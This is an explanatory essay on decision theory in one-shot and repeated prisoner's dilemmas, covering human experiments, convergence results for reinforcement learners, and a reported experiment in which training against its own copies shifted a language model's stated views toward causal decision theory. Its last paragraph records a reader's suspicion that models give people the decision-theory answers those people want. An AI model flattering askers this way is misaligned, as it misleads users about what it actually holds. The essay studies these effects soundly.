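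*Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) varied the payoffs instead of the information, using four games that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. As this payoff rose, the cooperation rate rose from 23% to 60%, and participants' predictions of the rate were close to the actual figures. A selfish CDT agent would defect in all four games. A selfish EDT agent might switch to cooperating, even if her p and q stay the same, because with a higher reward she needs less dependence between the players' choices to cooperate. People who like to cooperate with cooperators might switch because they expect more cooperation. Participants' predictions of the overall rate are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

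To hold beliefs about the other player fixed, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play a repeated dilemma against a computer and told them its strategy, which was to cooperate until they defected and then defect for good. Only 1–3% of subjects always chose as the theory of rational choice predicts, and 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. The computer was not a similar player, and its later moves responded to the subjects' moves. Still, if people choose this inconsistently when they know their opponent's strategy, researchers have little basis for inferring beliefs from choices.

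### What learning algorithms converge to

Researchers have more control over trained agents than over people, because they can choose what an agent experiences and how it learns. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm adjusts an agent's behavior toward acts that have earned higher rewards. In an early experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), basic learners faced versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma and learned to take the act with the higher expected reward. The way the environment generates rewards determines which act that is.

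In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues analyze environments that respond both to an agent's *policy* (here, its probability of taking each act) and to the act it takes. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car, whatever it does today, because they know that cars of its type are cautious. The agents are *value-based*, meaning they keep an estimate of the reward from each act and increasingly favor the act with the highest estimate.

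Suppose such an agent plays the standard game against a copy that always has the same policy, so that each cooperates with probability x. The two draw their acts independently, so the copy cooperates equally often whichever act the agent takes. Defecting therefore earns 1 more on average than cooperating at every value of x, as in the CDT calculation, and the agent learns to defect more often. Its copy does too, and the average reward over all rounds, 1 + x, falls from 2 toward 1.

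Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call a policy *ratifiable* if every act the agent sometimes takes under it has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. If a value-based agent's estimates become accurate and it settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them. In the standard game, the only ratifiable policy is to defect with probability 1.

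The agent uses the same rule throughout training, favoring the act with the higher estimate. Training changes only the estimates, which are the closest thing the agent has to beliefs. They come from rounds in which the copy had much the same policy whichever act the agent took, so they don't reflect the dependence between the two policies. An agent whose rule looks evidential can therefore learn to act as CDT recommends.

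The result depends on continued exploration. An agent that has stopped trying anything but cooperation may never discover that defecting gives a higher payoff, and so may keep cooperating. There can also be more than one ratifiable policy. If two copies each get 2 when both choose *a*, 1 when both choose *b*, and nothing when they mismatch, then always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable.

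Some agents never settle on a policy. When Death predicts which city the agent will be in, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes whichever act currently looks best can't do this, so its policy never converges. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where losing lowers the payoff ten times as much as winning raises it, the agents switched from one favorite move to another in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that these agents would never settle on a policy, but have not proved it.

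By contrast, a learner that assigns values to whole policies learns to cooperate if it compares rounds in which both copies always cooperated, where the average reward is 2, with rounds in which both always defected, where it is 1. The source of the rewards can also matter. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximizes a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of the agent's acts. The agent and the overseer use different decision theories, and which one describes the agent's behavior depends on the situation.

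### Training a language model against its copies

These theorems concern simple agents that have no opinions about decision theory. The 2026 post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment on whether similar training can change the views a language model expresses. The experiment used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each setting up a one-shot dilemma against another instance of Kimi with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the same prompt. In one, two market stalls must each hold or slash their prices. In another, each instance writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. Half the prompts used the standard game's payoffs, each reduced by 1. In the other half, a player who defected alone got 10. No prompt used words such as "prisoner" or "defect", but Kimi reliably identified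 the dilemma in its written reasoning.

At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. Each answer received the average score it would have earned against the other 15, and training made answers more likely if they scored above the group's average and less likely if below. Suppose 14 answers cooperate and 2 defect, and 1 is subtracted from each standard payoff. A cooperator scores (13 − 2)/15, or about 0.73, and a defector scores 28/15, or about 1.87. The group's average is 0.875, so training makes defection more likely. If all 16 answers make the same choice, they score the same, and training makes none of them more or less likely.

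Training converged after 70 steps, and Kimi's average score fell as it defected more. When readers asked whether the falling score meant the algorithm was broken, the researchers replied that the final model would score higher than the original against any fixed opponent. It scored worse only because its opponent had changed along with it. Training could reward cooperation by giving each instance the sum of both scores.

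The post includes Kimi's reasoning about the market stalls at three points in training. At step 1, Kimi first argued that slashing prices dominates, then went back and forth, and finally held its price because the other instance would do the same. It reached the same conclusion at step 35. At step 70, it slashed its price, though it still noted that the other vendor was an identical instance and would probably reason the same way. It dismissed this as a reason to cooperate because the two vendors chose simultaneously. Taken at face value, Kimi kept its belief that the two were alike but changed its rule for choosing an action. But these are three samples from one prompt, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what determined its answer.

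A change in beliefs could also explain the defection. Two instances of Kimi are not exact twins, since each draws its answer at random from the same probabilities. Let r be the shared probability of cooperating. An instance that knew r exactly would learn nothing about the other from its own choice, so even EDT would tell it to defect. If it knew only that r was either 0 or 1, its choice would settle the matter and EDT would recommend cooperating. If it thought every value of r equally likely, it would expect r to be 2/3 after cooperating and 1/3 after defecting. Δ would then be 1/3, too low for cooperation with the standard payoffs. In general,

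Δ = (variance of r) / (m(1 − m)),

where m is the probability it initially gives to cooperating. These are coupled beliefs of the kind that Meulemans and colleagues study. If training had made Kimi more certain of its own tendencies, an unchanged EDT rule could have switched from cooperating to defecting.

Defection is weaker evidence of causal reasoning on the prompts that gave a lone defector 10 points than in the standard game. If both instances cooperate with probability x on these prompts, each one's expected score is 9x − 8x² points, which is highest when x is about 0.56. The best shared policy therefore defects about 44% of the time.

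### The change in Kimi's stated views

Questions about theory are a better test of whether the rule changed, because the question can specify what the agent should believe. The researchers used DTBench, a benchmark that Oesterheld and others published in 2024. Its capability questions have correct answers and test whether a model understands decision theory, such as what a given theory implies in a particular case. A model can understand CDT perfectly and still reject it, and the benchmark's attitude questions test which view or choice the model favors.

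On the 130 attitude questions, an answer can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Some questions never mention a theory. For example, a question might be whether to vote in an election, with voting counted as the EDT answer. After training, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from EDT-only to CDT-only, and 2 moved the other way. Another moved from neither to CDT-only. The net shift from EDT-only to CDT-only was about 32% of the questions where Kimi had originally agreed with EDT only. If each of the 26 switches between EDT-only and CDT-only had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 24 going toward CDT-only would have been about five in a million.

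Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly. Any decline was barely distinguishable from noise, so confusion about the theories probably doesn't explain the shift.

Most of the 24 answers concerned situations that resemble the training games. Eight involved several parties, seven a predictor, three a copy in a prisoner's dilemma and three a stag hunt. Only three were abstract, and both of the answers that moved toward EDT were also abstract. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence of a change in Kimi's abstract views. An open-ended question about which decision theory is correct gives better evidence. In 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name CDT.

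Kimi's answers after training also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 responses before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. When they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in that dilemma, it answered yes in 0 of 20 responses both before and after training. The forum's users mostly favor cooperating, and Kimi's reasoning after training still tended to end in agreement with them. If training had only replaced one decision rule with another, Kimi should have answered both questions the same way.

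The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They designed the environments to produce it with few resources, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models on such direct copies of the twin dilemma. More realistic multi-agent training might push models toward CDT much more weakly, though there could be far more of this training. They have no good estimate of the effect in commercial models, and further training might easily reverse it.

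They also suggest ways to prevent it. A model could work out which policy it would selfishly want every instance to follow, then follow that policy itself. With the standard payoffs it would always cooperate, so there would be no defecting answers for training to reinforce. But if a lone defector got 4 points instead of 2, the best policy would be to cooperate 75% of the time. A model that couldn't randomize reliably might then drift toward constant defection, unless it had an outside source of random numbers. Alternatively, trainers could tell the model to reason causally in these games, hoping it would stop once the instruction was removed. The researchers warn that this could instead produce more defection for training to reinforce.

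So far, more capable models have tended to favor CDT less. When the researchers put their open question to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each named FDT in all 100 of its answers. One of the benchmark's developers takes the general trend as a sign that AI companies are not yet doing much training that would push models toward CDT. A reader suspects that models give people who ask about decision theory the answers those people are likely to want. Stated preferences can't rule this out, and one commenter called for a benchmark of how such models actually choose.
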